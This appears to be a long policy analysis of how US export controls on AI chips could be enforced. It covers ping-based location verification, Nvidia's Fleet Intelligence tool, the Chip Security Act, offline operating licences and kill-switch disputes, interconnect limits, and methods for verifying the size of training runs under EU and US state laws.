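A chip that answers a ping within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 km of the verifier, because its signal can't travel faster than light, but it is probably much closer. An engineer at the chip-security company Rambus, interviewed in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, says internet signals travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, which would reduce the limit to 400 km. Cables also take detours, routers hold up traffic and the chip needs time to sign its reply. If those delays took up 3 of the 4 milliseconds, the chip would be within 100 km. But the verifier can't tell how much of the delay comes from distance, so the safe limit is still 600 km, and every extra millisecond of delay adds 150 km. Sending many pings and using the fastest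 reply removes some of the delay from congestion.

More landmarks narrow the area. If two landmarks 900 km apart each receive a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip has to be within 600 km of both. That leaves a lens-shaped area 300 km wide and nearly 800 km long. A third landmark could rule out much of that area.

IAPS expects a precision of roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the landmarks and the calculation. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's figure as about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. At the speed of light, an unexplained round-trip delay of a fifth of a millisecond adds 30 km to the estimated distance.

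Export officials often need to know only that a chip is not in a restricted country, which IAPS distinguishes from the harder problem of locating a chip anywhere. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, the closest Chinese province, so if a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km and therefore outside China. This is harder in Vietnam, because Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. A landmark there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out China by itself.

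### What the verifier has to assume

The calculation is reliable only if the chip's key and the landmarks are secure. Someone who extracted a chip's key could put it in another device near the landmark and send the chip itself to China. An attacker who took over a landmark could falsify the timings for every chip that reports to it.

A smuggler might also interfere with the network. Adding delay is easy, but it only makes the chip look farther away, which doesn't help an owner who has to show that it is close. Reducing delay is more useful, and IAPS warns that dark fibre, unused cable that a company can lease for its own traffic, avoids much of the congestion and routing of the public internet. If the verifier assumed ordinary internet speeds, a distant chip on such a line would look closer than it is. Calculating with the speed of light avoids this mistake, but it widens the circle in which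 the chip could be, so the verifier needs landmarks nearer to the chips.

Avellar and Grunewald propose two defences. One is a dense network of landmarks around countries where diversion is likely. The other is a central registry that ties each chip to a specific place, so a smuggler would have to imitate the delays expected there. IAPS thinks a registry would make large-scale faking impractical for most non-state adversaries, but considers the timing method itself vulnerable to moderately and highly capable attackers.

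Pings also work only while the chip is switched on and connected, so they can't track it through ports and warehouses, where much of the alleged diversion in the Super Micro case took place. US authorities have partly filled this gap by hiding tracking devices in selected high-risk shipments, according to Techzine's *US authorities trace AI servers with hidden trackers*, but a verifier can't do that for every server.

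Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. A GPU in Singapore could be running services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China (Tech Policy Press, *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*).

The owner of a diverted chip can also stop it from replying. A missing reply gives investigators a lead but proves little, since the chip might have failed or the owner might have changed the network. IAPS describes the method as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about their chips, so it works best when the rules require those claims and somebody investigates the chips that don't reply.

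### Why the cost estimates differ

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the same paper, put the cost higher, at under $1 million to develop the firmware plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks.

The annual figure is the number of servers multiplied by their yearly price. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that IAPS expected a full network to need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. At that price, $1 million would pay for ten servers for four years, so the lower estimate can't include a worldwide network of dedicated machines. It seems to be for a small system that shows chips are outside restricted countries. Hosting landmarks on existing cloud servers could also cost less than adding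 new servers.

CSET's September report calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" for a larger system, in which a central body knows where each chip should be, even after several resales, and inspectors follow up leads.

The landmarks would cost the industry little in any of these versions. Even $12.5 million a year, spread over 100,000 chips, is $125 per chip, while Chinese universities paid roughly $30,000 for each restricted chip. Investigating suspicious results may be harder to fund. Avellar and Grunewald say BIS has a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million the administration has requested for the agency for 2027 would fully solve these problems.

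### Inspectors, cameras and return requests

CSET compared location methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It concluded that pings would work best, with physical inspections to investigate leads. Pings scale better than inspections as the number of chips grows, but inspectors can examine hardware that is offline.

An inspector needs to know which chips to expect, but BIS's records show what exporters have shipped to a customer over time, not what is in the building today. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres in one special authorisation programme, and suggest extending such a requirement to others. Because visits are expensive and intrusive, they would reserve inspections for high-risk exports and suspicious results.

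Video is a cheaper way to verify a chip's location. A data centre could install fixed cameras, each within view of another so that any tampering would be recorded. Nuclear inspectors already use cameras in tamper-indicating housings. Alternatively, an employee could carry a camera through the building while a remote auditor gives directions. The main worry in both cases is AI-generated footage. An auditor can make footage harder to fake by asking for something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Some nuclear facilities also combine cameras with laser scanners, so a cheater has to fool both.

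BIS could also use random return requests. It would pick serial numbers from a registry and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate, where staff would check each chip and send it back. This should cause little disruption, because data centres already swap out faulty hardware. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% were replaced each year.

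| Check | Can it cover chips in storage? | Main way to cheat | Avellar and Grunewald's effectiveness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed signals | No | Disguise the network delay | High |
| On-site inspection | Yes | Move or replace equipment before the visit | High |
| Fixed cameras | Only where installed | Substitute a false video feed | Medium |
| Directed video walkthrough | Yes | Stage the scene or alter the video | Medium |
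| Random return requests | Yes | Send a replica or a relabelled chip | High |

CSET considers pings more robust than requests to mail chips in for inspection. The 48-hour deadline is a weak point because a smuggler who still controlled the chips might be able to return one in time. A flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours. Doing this repeatedly would be much riskier, especially if the chips had to pass through customs each time. Chips already sold to a university or data centre in China would be harder to get back.

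### What Nvidia's software does

Developers have built a rudimentary ping-based system for the H100. Transformer reports that the demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. It showed that existing chips can send signed replies to timed requests, but it did not show that the system could withstand attempts to cheat it.

Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. The software is free, and installation was optional. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, the tool shows a company where its GPUs are, monitors their condition and uses cryptography to check their integrity. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that the tool estimates location from server data and communication delays.

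On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would make the tool compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Neoclouds will be able to use the tool's results to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. Earlier that month, NVIDIA had made monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

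The company says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if each one had the computing power of five H100s, together they would make up about 3% of the world's stock, which already exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents in January.

Voltgrid News adds that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The tool reportedly supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, although the H100 can also sign reports about itself. The requirement may also miss some of the likeliest smugglers, because resellers and front companies that claim to be buying servers for their own use are not neoclouds.

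The sales chief of one supplier with customers in Malaysia told Martin that the company would promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval for GPUs. But he worried that the new export rules would slow sales to honest buyers.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026. The bill would require some form of verification for exported advanced AI chips, but not necessarily pings. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic who wants faster action, quotes the main clauses of the committee's version.

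Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can, as far as practicable, reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Commerce could choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. By the same deadline, it would have to issue a rule requiring reports to BIS, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, whenever a mechanism fails to rule out diversion.

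That reporting rule could matter more than the choice of mechanism. It would cover chips that stop replying as well as those found in the wrong country, so BIS would learn of either problem without first having to prove smuggling.

Stronger features might not become compulsory until four years after enactment, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them. The original bill of May 2025 gave Commerce 180 days to require basic mechanisms and one year to assess stronger ones. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, and objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which could give a cheater time to prepare.

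The bill would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Without such a record, a landmark could show that a replying chip is in Malaysia, but BIS might not know that 1,000 others should be there too. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, and letting companies try different verification methods before BIS decides whether to mandate one.

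### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, has opposed the bill. In July 2025 it joined other trade groups in calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a technical review before Congress legislated, as Transformer reported. In March 2026 it called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

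Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff disagreed. He told MIT Technology Review in November that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America, which relayed his account, reports that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his word alone doesn't settle the matter. But Nvidia now plans to require some customers to use location software, which makes it hard to argue that the basic technology is infeasible.

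The association has a better case if "feasible" means that the system must withstand determined cheating. A tool that locates cooperative customers' chips is on the market, but nobody has publicly shown one that keeps working when the owner controls the building and the network and wants to fake the chip's location. The committee's version doesn't require that much, since it covers techniques that are feasible when the Act takes effect, and audits would qualify.

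Other objections concern trust. Nvidia fears that foreign customers will see tracking as a step towards backdoors, and Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of its chips. Buyers might turn to Huawei instead. Supporters at CAIS Action Fund reply that a ping reveals a chip's approximate region but nothing about its data or computations, and that operators already collect more intrusive information, such as power consumption. A researcher at the Institute for Progress told Semiconductor Engineering that verification could help exports by letting the United States sell more chips to countries it only partly trusts.

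As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law, but it is close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported in July that senators would include it in a package of amendments, along with two other chip bills. House and Senate leaders later agreed to add all three to the final defence bill, and Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Negotiators expected to release the text within days. The Act's final wording may differ from the committee's version.

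### How much assurance this gives against smugglers

Verification gives high assurance of a chip's location if the chip is installed and replying. To fake the location of 5,000 chips, a smuggler would have to extract the key from each one or find a weakness in the firmware, the landmarks or the timing rules that worked for all of them. It would be much cheaper to ship the chips to China and invent a reason why they don't reply.

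A landmark can ping every registered chip, so the verifier wouldn't need random samples and would notice if thousands didn't reply. Hardware failures couldn't explain that many, because at the replacement rate in the supercomputing study, a company with 5,000 chips would replace only about 22 a year.

A smuggler whose chips didn't reply to location checks could plausibly claim that the servers were still in boxes. A legitimate buyer might well take weeks to install its equipment, and the Super Micro case suggests that this is long enough to send many servers to China. A regulator would therefore need to set a deadline for each chip's first reply and send someone to open the boxes if no reply arrived by then. BIS would probably discover the loss of a few thousand chips within months if it had that deadline, a complete registry and enough inspectors. Otherwise, it might collect a long list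 of chips that hadn't replied and never learn which ones had been smuggled.

CSET expects location verification to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to its shortcomings. The leads are more likely to deter intermediaries than the final buyer in China, because the buyer's chips work just as well if they don't respond to location checks.

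## Do export controls need chips that can be limited or switched off?

A buyer in China can ignore location checks and keep using diverted chips. A built-in limit would slow or stop those chips.

A remote off-switch would be unreliable because an "off" signal might not reach chips that are in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet (Petrie, 2025, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*). The main proposals therefore make a chip stop by itself unless its owner keeps obtaining permission to run it. CNAS calls these permissions operating licences, which are separate from the export licence that BIS grants before a sale.

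### How an offline licence works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a version that a firmware update might add to existing chips. The licence is a small file containing the chip's identifier, the licence's own number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with its private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. The chip then goes through these steps:

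1. After secure boot, the chip looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, has a higher number than any licence already used, grants a sensible allowance and has a valid signature.
3. If no licence passes, the chip shows an error and does no computing.
4. If one passes, the chip records the number so that nobody can use the licence again, adds the allowance to a counter and works normally.
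5. The counter falls with every clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up in about a week. The system is "offline" because the chip never needs a network connection. The owner can email a list of chip identifiers to the regulator and load the licences by hand.

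A RAND Corporation working paper by Kulp and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a more general scheme. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the scheme combines a licence, a meter and a throttling action. The meter could count energy use, arithmetic or memory transfers instead of clock cycles, and the throttling could slow the chip without stopping it. For instance, if an expired licence cut performance to 1%, 5,000 chips would do the work of 50.

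Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. Nvidia's documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary features, including protection against loading older firmware. Intel already sells licences that unlock functions on some of its chips, and in 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some graphics cards. Petrie thinks licensing would probably be simpler than the mining restrictions because the chip wouldn't have to tell one kind of work from another.

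### Why licences still depend on detection

A licence doesn't show where a chip is. In the Super Micro case, Company-1 looked like a legitimate customer, so a regulator would probably have sent it licences for all its servers. The smugglers could then have forwarded the licences to China.

The regulator needs a reason to withhold a licence. Petrie suggests stopping renewals when a random inspection finds that chips are missing. BIS could also make renewal depend on a recent location check, with inspections for data centres that keep their chips offline. Smugglers would then gain much less by ignoring location checks, because the licence for a chip that didn't reply would soon expire.

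How soon depends on the length of the licence. Petrie would record used licences in eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can blow only once, but a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, licences would have to last at least 18 days for 100 fuses to cover five years, or three months for 20 fuses.

An owner could also save up licences to use after the regulator cut off the supply. To prevent this, the regulator could issue new licences only after receiving attested proof that the chip had used its earlier ones. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number at start-up and accept only a licence that the regulator has signed for that number. This doesn't use up fuses, but the owner has to contact the regulator each time the chip restarts.

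### Why licences need stronger security than pings

Unlike the smugglers, the final buyer may only need to get the chips working, and may have years to try without facing inspections. Broken seals wouldn't deter such a buyer, so the chip itself has to withstand tampering.

If someone fakes a location check, BIS loses a lead but can still investigate through customs records, inspections or informants. Someone who breaks the licensing system may be able to run the chips without a license for as long as the hardware lasts, and the same method could work on every other chip with the same weakness.

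The firmware version is especially exposed to this. Petrie notes that if the chip maker signs and releases firmware with a flaw, attackers can keep exploiting it on any chip whose owner hasn't installed a later version. CNAS argues that licensing could help by forcing owners to update. That would work only if the chip maker found the flaw before attackers did, since a chip that had already escaped the licensing system wouldn't need another licence.

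Rohlf (2024), a sceptic about these mechanisms, argues that the cost of an attack has to grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. Suppose a team spends $10 million finding a software flaw that unlocks 17,000 chips, which might cost about $30,000 each, or $510 million in total. The attack comes to about $600 per chip, or 2% of the purchase price. If each chip instead needed $10,000 of laboratory work, unlocking all of them would cost $170 million.

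Petrie's 2025 design is meant to make tampering difficult by putting thousands of small security circuits in each chip. Each circuit checks its own licences and controls something the chip needs, such as a switch that routes data. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the functions they control. The circuits store only a public key, so they contain no secret to extract. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100-sized chip.

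Petrie mainly considers an adversary with a secret $1 billion project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That budget allows at most $100,000 per chip, more than three times what Chinese universities paid for restricted chips. A government might still pay that much if it couldn't get the computing power elsewhere. Petrie treats a state openly attacking the chips as a more ambitious test, and suggests adding circuits that use different kinds of cryptography, or no cryptography, in case one kind fails. The design is for future chips and could not be added to those already sold.

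### Limiting how chips connect

A government might want to let a customer run AI models without letting it train a leading one. RAND proposed doing this with a "fixed set", in which the manufacturer would assemble chips into a pod and authorise each chip to exchange data quickly only with the others in that pod. Connections outside the pod would be very slow, so the owner couldn't easily join many pods into a large training cluster.

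O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable version, in which chips check one another's cryptographic identities and a regulator sets how many can connect. One way to enforce either limit would be to encrypt the traffic leaving each chip and give the keys only to authorised partners. The adjustable version would make repairs easier, because with a fixed set the manufacturer would need a secure way to admit a replacement whenever a chip failed.

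An attacker might not have to compromise every chip. If several pods each trained a copy of the model on different data, a few compromised devices could carry the combined results between pods. The owner might also send data, more slowly, through the servers' ordinary processors. By contrast, evading a per-chip licence would require compromising every chip the evader wanted to use.

Training methods that need less communication make the problem worse. Suppose two pods are each training a copy of a model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. If they combine their updates after every step, at two bytes per parameter, each pod has to send 200 gigabytes per step, which takes 160 gigabits per second if a step lasts ten seconds. If the pods work separately for 100 steps before combining their results, the average falls to 1.6 gigabits per second.

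The model may learn less efficiently this way, but a speed limit that blocks the usual method might allow the slower one. O'Gara and colleagues cite several 2024 projects on decentralised training and warn that progress would weaken limits on connections more than it would weaken licences or location checks. They don't specify how small the pods or how slow the outside connections would have to be. The regulator could keep lowering an adjustable limit as methods improved, but a very low limit might interfere with ordinary tasks such as moving models between machines.

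A fixed set also does little to prevent the use of finished models, since an owner can run separate copies in separate pods. If an export control is meant to deny a buyer AI computing power altogether, slowing the connections between pods won't achieve that.

### The dispute over kill switches

In 2025, after the United States lifted restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain whether the chip had hidden access points, according to *Nvidia Firmly Denies Any Secret Backdoors or Kill Switches in Its GPUs* (Kicevski, 2025). Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., then publicly repeated that its GPUs had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, according to *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (MLex, 2025).

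Reber's NVIDIA post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also opposes adding such features, arguing that they would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and damage trust in American technology. It cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with a built-in way for the US government to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in that chip. The post also compares a GPU kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

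Part of this objection is about secrecy, but an offline licence need not be secret. The owner could know when it would expire, and a basic licence request would contain only the chip's identifier. CNAS, which supports operating licences, also treats the Clipper Chip as a design to avoid. Even with an open system, though, a data centre in Malaysia would depend on the US government to renew its licences.

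Nvidia's warning about single points of failure is harder to answer. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie warns that the chips would stop permanently if an attacker destroyed every copy of the key. The regulator could keep backups in several places, but each one would be another target for thieves. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage, and so would requiring several parties to approve each licence.

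Ordinary failures could also hurt lawful users. A network outage might stop new licences from arriving, so Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with emergency delivery by satellite or storage device. Longer licences protect honest owners from interruptions but give smugglers more time to use their chips. A faulty location check would probably lead to an enquiry, whereas a faulty licensing system could shut down a whole data centre.

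The post lists medical scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars among the products that use Nvidia GPUs. CNAS wants the mechanisms mainly on specialised data-centre chips, which would exclude many of those products. A hospital or airport that relied on a cloud service running on the restricted chips would still be at risk.

### Lost sales and new exports

Customers might avoid a chip that another government can disable, but a company might be able to sell that chip where it couldn't sell an unrestricted one.

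An earlier proposal for exported machinery raised the same issue. *Digitizing Export Controls*, by the American think tank CSIS, examined a security chip that would track a product's use and let someone turn it off remotely. In interviews, company representatives worried that sharing data with the US government would make their products less attractive, especially if foreign rivals sold an equivalent. CSIS suggested that manufacturers might accept the technology only if they couldn't otherwise get an export licence and no equivalent product was available without it. For AI chips, the second condition gets harder to meet as Huawei's products improve.

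In October 2023, BIS asked for technical ways to limit the training of large AI models, and said chips with those features could become exempt from some controls. CNAS suggested a promise of access to export markets for chip makers that build specified security features. This could include a more lenient policy on sales to lower-risk customers in China.

In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposed a more limited role for security features. The US rules at the time let a company in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 H100s a year without an export licence. Burga would have cut this to 200 in countries where diversion was a particular concern, unless the chips had certified security features. If the features failed, smugglers would be no better off than under the existing rules. Burga opposed using the features to justify sales to China or Russia, where a government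 might help defeat them. BIS has since rescinded the broader framework behind those rules, but a government could still use this approach to reward security features without relying on them to make a dangerous sale safe.

The United States then made some chip sales to China possible without requiring a built-in limit. Willkie's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) explains that the January 2026 rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the conditions on H200 sales are difficult to audit and enforce. Operating licences could give BIS some control after delivery, but chip makers have less reason to develop them if they can get export approval without them.

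### When a limit is worth its cost

For exports to countries where inspectors can visit, BIS should first establish a chip registry, location checks and a way to follow up missing replies. Without these, it wouldn't know whose licences to withhold. A firmware licence could then be useful for shipments that BIS already intends to approve but considers risky. It would make diverted chips less valuable, and if someone broke it, BIS would still have the other checks.

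A firmware licence isn't a good enough reason for BIS to approve a sale to China that it would otherwise refuse. To approve such a sale, BIS would need chips that could withstand years of physical attack, and the total cost of unlocking them would have to rise with each chip. Independent specialists would have to try to break the chips' security before the sale. The buyer must also have no easy way to get comparable chips without the limit, or the restriction would mostly divert sales to another supplier.

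The case for a limit is also much stronger where diversion is common. Suppose BIS requires licences for 100,000 exported chips, faults stop every lawfully held chip for one day a year, and the licensing system stops each diverted chip after a month. If 1% of the chips are diverted, lawful owners lose 99,000 chip-days in the first year, while barred users lose 335,000. If only 0.1% are diverted, lawful owners lose almost 100,000 and barred users only 33,500. A government might accept the second result if it cared much more about a rival's computing power than about its own customers' losses.

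## Does licensing or reporting of large training runs need special hardware?

A regulator can visit the offices of a domestic company that trains a large model, question its staff and seize its records. Lawmakers have so far relied on those powers and have not required any special features in the chips. Export controls are harder to enforce this way, because a buyer in China who unlocks smuggled chips has little to fear from a US court.

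### What the laws require

The EU has the lowest of the main thresholds, at 10²⁵ FLOP. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, and must keep records of how it estimated the training compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the developer can contest the presumption that the model poses systemic risk by showing that its capabilities don't. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information, test models, require a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover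 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers that exceed it and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and generally resembles the other two laws, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Unlike them, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028.

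The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used the same threshold. It also required reports on computing clusters with fast networking and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s.

All of these rules impose reporting or safety duties. None requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before starting a large run, as true licensing would, and no other jurisdiction appears to require it today. Ansari describes compute licensing as already embedded in law, but Ansari's examples are the EU Act and the revoked US order, which only attach duties to a threshold.

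Reporting can happen after training. In Illinois, for instance, a developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a model. But a licensing authority would have to judge a run's size from the developer's plans, then make sure the developer kept to them.

### A company with a lot to lose

The likely cheater is a well-funded company that wants to stay in business, so it is at worst a covert adversary. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed for 100 days. Many people would know about a cluster that size, even if only a few trusted employees knew that the company had misreported its use.

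Developers would have more reason to evade a licensing rule than a reporting rule. Hiding a run from a reporting law would mostly spare a developer paperwork and publicity, whereas a developer that was refused a license could gain a whole model by training it anyway.

The penalties also vary. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model at around $100 million, so the fine would be about 1% of that cost. The EU could fine a company with €20 billion in turnover up to €600 million.

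### Evidence that needs no new chips

If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has records of the developer's usage. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) examines these records, drawing partly on interviews with cloud companies. Customers can hardly alter the billing data. Providers also log power use and traffic between machines to keep their services running, but they don't normally inspect a customer's code or data.

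A regulator can use billing data to calculate the most computation a customer could have done. If that maximum is below the threshold, the regulator doesn't need to know what the customer was running. A cloud company could also add up each customer's chip-hours and send a warning when they reach a set fraction of the threshold.

Identity checks are less reliable, because customers can give false details. But few customers rent tens of thousands of chips, so cloud companies could investigate each of these customers closely. *Governing Through the Cloud* compares this to the checks banks make on high-risk clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the people who ultimately own a company.

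Electricity records also cover clusters that a developer owns, but power use doesn't rise in proportion to performance. Ansari notes that no published study has measured how often power readings alone would cause false alarms.

Auditors can examine a company's internal records. In Illinois, they will need expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They will assess the company's compliance and internal controls, and the company will have to publish a redacted version of their report. However, the audit requirement applies only to companies already classed as large frontier developers, so a company whose records showed every run below the threshold would not have to hire an auditor.

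An employee might expose such a company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers in Illinois must provide an anonymous reporting process and update the employee every month, while New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. According to Wilson Sonsini, employees in California can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees.

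Rewards could encourage more people to come forward. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds shared $83 million. The same percentages of New York's maximum fine for a first violation would be $100,000 to $300,000, which may not be enough to persuade a well-paid AI researcher.

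### Can software recognise a training run?

Workload classifiers are programs that distinguish training from other work. The 95% accuracy that Ansari cites for them came from a different task. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the dataset behind that figure, which contained 3,430 labelled jobs, all of them AI training. The classifiers had to identify which kind of neural network each job was training, so their accuracy doesn't show how well they would tell training from a weather simulation or from inference (running a finished model). The researchers also ran the jobs themselves, and nobody was trying to disguise them.

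Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have since provided better evidence in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training jobs.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training to fool the classifier and retraining it on each new disguise. On servers with several GPUs, it caught at least 99.6% of disguised training, even when the disguise was new to it. The hardest disguises came from an attacker who had studied the classifier's inner workings, and it caught only 43–87% of those before it was trained on them. The most successful disguise used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that updates a small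 add-on to the model, and hid each update among long stretches of inference.

Mixing training with other work this way is poorly suited to training a frontier model from scratch. If only a tenth of a cluster's work were training, a developer would need ten times as many chips to finish on time. A company with millions of users might waste less, because the other work could be inference it had to do anyway.

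A cloud company needs no new hardware to use such a classifier on a customer who rents its chips, because the company controls the system that collects the readings. If the customer owned the chips, it could forge the readings.

### Estimating the size of a run

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model on 25,000 H100s for 100 days, at an average of 40% of peak speed. A regulator can estimate the total with this formula:

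**FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds**

With a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the result is 25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁵, which is below the American threshold of 10²⁶. Fairly small errors could put it on the other side:

| What the regulator assumes | Estimated total | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 chips, 40% utilisation, 100 days | 8.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
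| 110 days instead of 100 | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 30,000 chips instead of 25,000 | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 50% utilisation instead of 40% | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 27,500 chips, 45% utilisation, 105 days | 1.12 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 22,500 chips, 35% utilisation, 95 days | 6.5 × 10²⁵ | No |

The number format can matter more than any of these. If the developer trained with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, the same cluster could perform 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation. The European Commission counts operations equally, whatever their format.

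Even experts' estimates of the chips needed for a training run can be far off. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that a developer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, that many H100s would perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so about 38,000 would be enough.

The regulator can check the hardware estimate against the model's size and the amount of training data. For the usual kind of language model, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens would need 6 × 400 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the hardware estimate. If the developer claimed to have used only 25 trillion tokens, it would have to explain what the other 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations were used for.

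There might be an innocent explanation if chips perform more operations than the developer reports. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and compute them again later, which can increase the number of operations by up to a third. The Commission doesn't count the repeated operations.

The Commission also accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is within 30% of the true figure. An honest developer could therefore report 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that used 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold. This matters only for runs near the threshold, because no plausible error would put the estimate for a run that used 100,000 H100s for several months below it.

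### Clusters that the developer owns

A developer with its own cluster doesn't leave billing records with a cloud company, but it would struggle to hide its purchase of the chips. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), hardware for a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over many sites would cost several billion dollars, and investigators could easily detect private spending on that scale. The regulator would know that the developer had the chips, but would have to rely on the developer's own logs to learn how they had been used.

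A meter inside each chip could provide independent evidence. Adapting the counters on existing chips would be the cheapest option. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a cheating owner, because firmware can access the counters, but suggests it for near-term domestic rules where companies cooperate.

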